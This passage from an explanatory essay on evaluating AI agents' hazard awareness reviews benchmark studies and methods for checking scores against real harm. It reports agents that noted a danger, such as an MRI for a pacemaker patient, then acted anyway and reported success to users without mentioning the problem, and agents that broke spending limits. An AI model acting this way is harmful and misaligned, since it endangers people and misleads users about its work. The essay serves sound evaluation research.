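Lost information doesn't explain all of the harm. A later version of the same DeepSeek model wrote down the conflict in at least 81% of the runs in which it went on to cause harm. In one run, it noted that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, added "Hmm. This is a potential safety issue", and then booked the scan. These agents usually reported success to the user without mentioning the problem. What a model writes doesn't always determine what it does, but such runs are hard to describe as failures to notice.

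The problem also occurs with limits unrelated to danger. In some tasks the researchers replaced the safety limit with a spending limit, such as a maximum price for a tour. When the limit appeared only on screen, DeepSeek broke it in 93–100% of runs, more often than it ignored the equivalent safety limits. Agents of this kind seem to make poor use of any condition they come across partway through a task.

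Leading commercial models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 made none of the harmful bookings, and GPT-6.1 Sol made 4% of them at its lowest reasoning setting. They completed 78% and 84% of the safe tasks, so some of their safety came from acting less often. Still, these results count against the claim that AI agents in general recognise dangers and then ignore them.

### Not recognising, or not acting?

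*IS-Bench* (2025), an older benchmark, seems to contradict the newer ones. It tested household agents and concluded that their main weakness was failing to recognise risks, since they could follow safety requirements when given them explicitly. Even the best models took only about a quarter of the precautions needed before a risky step.

The studies agree more in their results than in their conclusions. In both the household tasks and the hot-tub bookings, agents acted safely far more often when they were told about the danger. The newer studies also show that models can often find the danger themselves when asked to look. Cedar, the invented model, fits this pattern because it could infer a hazard only when asked about danger. Many apparent failures to act on a noticed danger are therefore failures to notice it without prompting.

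In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap between noticing a hazard and acting on it by dividing the work between two copies of a model. Their simulated kitchens contained hazards such as a phone in the sink, which a robot should remove before washing anything. Given a written description of each scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% of the hazards when asked, but chose the right corrective step for only 60.1% while planning a household task. Qwen3-VL-32B identified 57.2% and corrected 19.7%. When one copy of Qwen looked for hazards and passed its findings to the copy planning the task, the share corrected rose to 32.5%.

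Telling the planner about the hazard helped, but many hazards remained. The shortfall may come partly from strict marking, because a model had to choose one particular action and label it as removing a hazard. A model that planned to deal with the phone a step later got no credit. The recognition scores are too generous, because nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had put none. The models are well behind current ones, and the researchers tested Gemini on only 100 examples.

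Testers should score noticing while the agent is doing its job. Separate questions are still useful for finding out why it failed. If the agent deletes the only copy of somebody's records, questioning a second instance of the agent can help show whether it had learned that there was no backup. But a good answer from a model with no other task is weak evidence that the records are safe.

### Checking machine scores against real harm

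All of these agent studies simulate the harm. The patients whose danger signs the mortality models missed (see the previous section) were also constructed by researchers. A machine equivalent of the Queensland study of drivers would have to compare AI systems' test scores with what happens to real people.

Some hospitals use software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their records show which patients died, but not which patients would have died without the warning. Suppose the software raises the alarm for 100 patients, 30 of whom would die without early treatment, and doctors save 20 of them. The records then show 100 alarms and 10 deaths. An analyst who counted the other 90 alarms as false would be wrong about the 20 that helped save a patient.

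A hospital can avoid this by first running the software silently, recording its alarms without showing them to anyone, and then checking them against what happened to patients under ordinary care. This tests only whether the software notices danger. To find out whether its alarms save lives, the hospital could show them on randomly chosen wards and compare deaths there with deaths on the other wards. The software could pass the first test and fail the second if, for instance, doctors had already spotted the same patients or had stopped paying attention to the alarms.

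Detecting a difference like Queensland's, between 80 and 100 crashes per 1,000 drivers, takes about 3,200 drivers in each group. A company might have that many automated cars, but if they all run the same software, they all have the same test score. They then count as one driver, and no one can calculate a correlation from one driver. After the Uber and Cruise crashes, investigators could work out what the software got wrong, but not whether a car with a better hazard score would have crashed less often.

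Comparing kinds of hazard makes more sense. Suppose version 1 of a car's software misses 30% of the pedestrians hidden behind vans in a hazard test, version 2 misses 10%, and both miss 5% of the cars that cut in. If the test predicts what happens on the road, version 2 should have fewer near misses with hidden pedestrians per thousand vans passed than version 1, but about as many near misses with cars that cut in. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so the company wouldn't have to wait for people to get hurt. If version 2 had fewer near misses of both kinds, the company would have reason to suspect that the car was simply driving more slowly.
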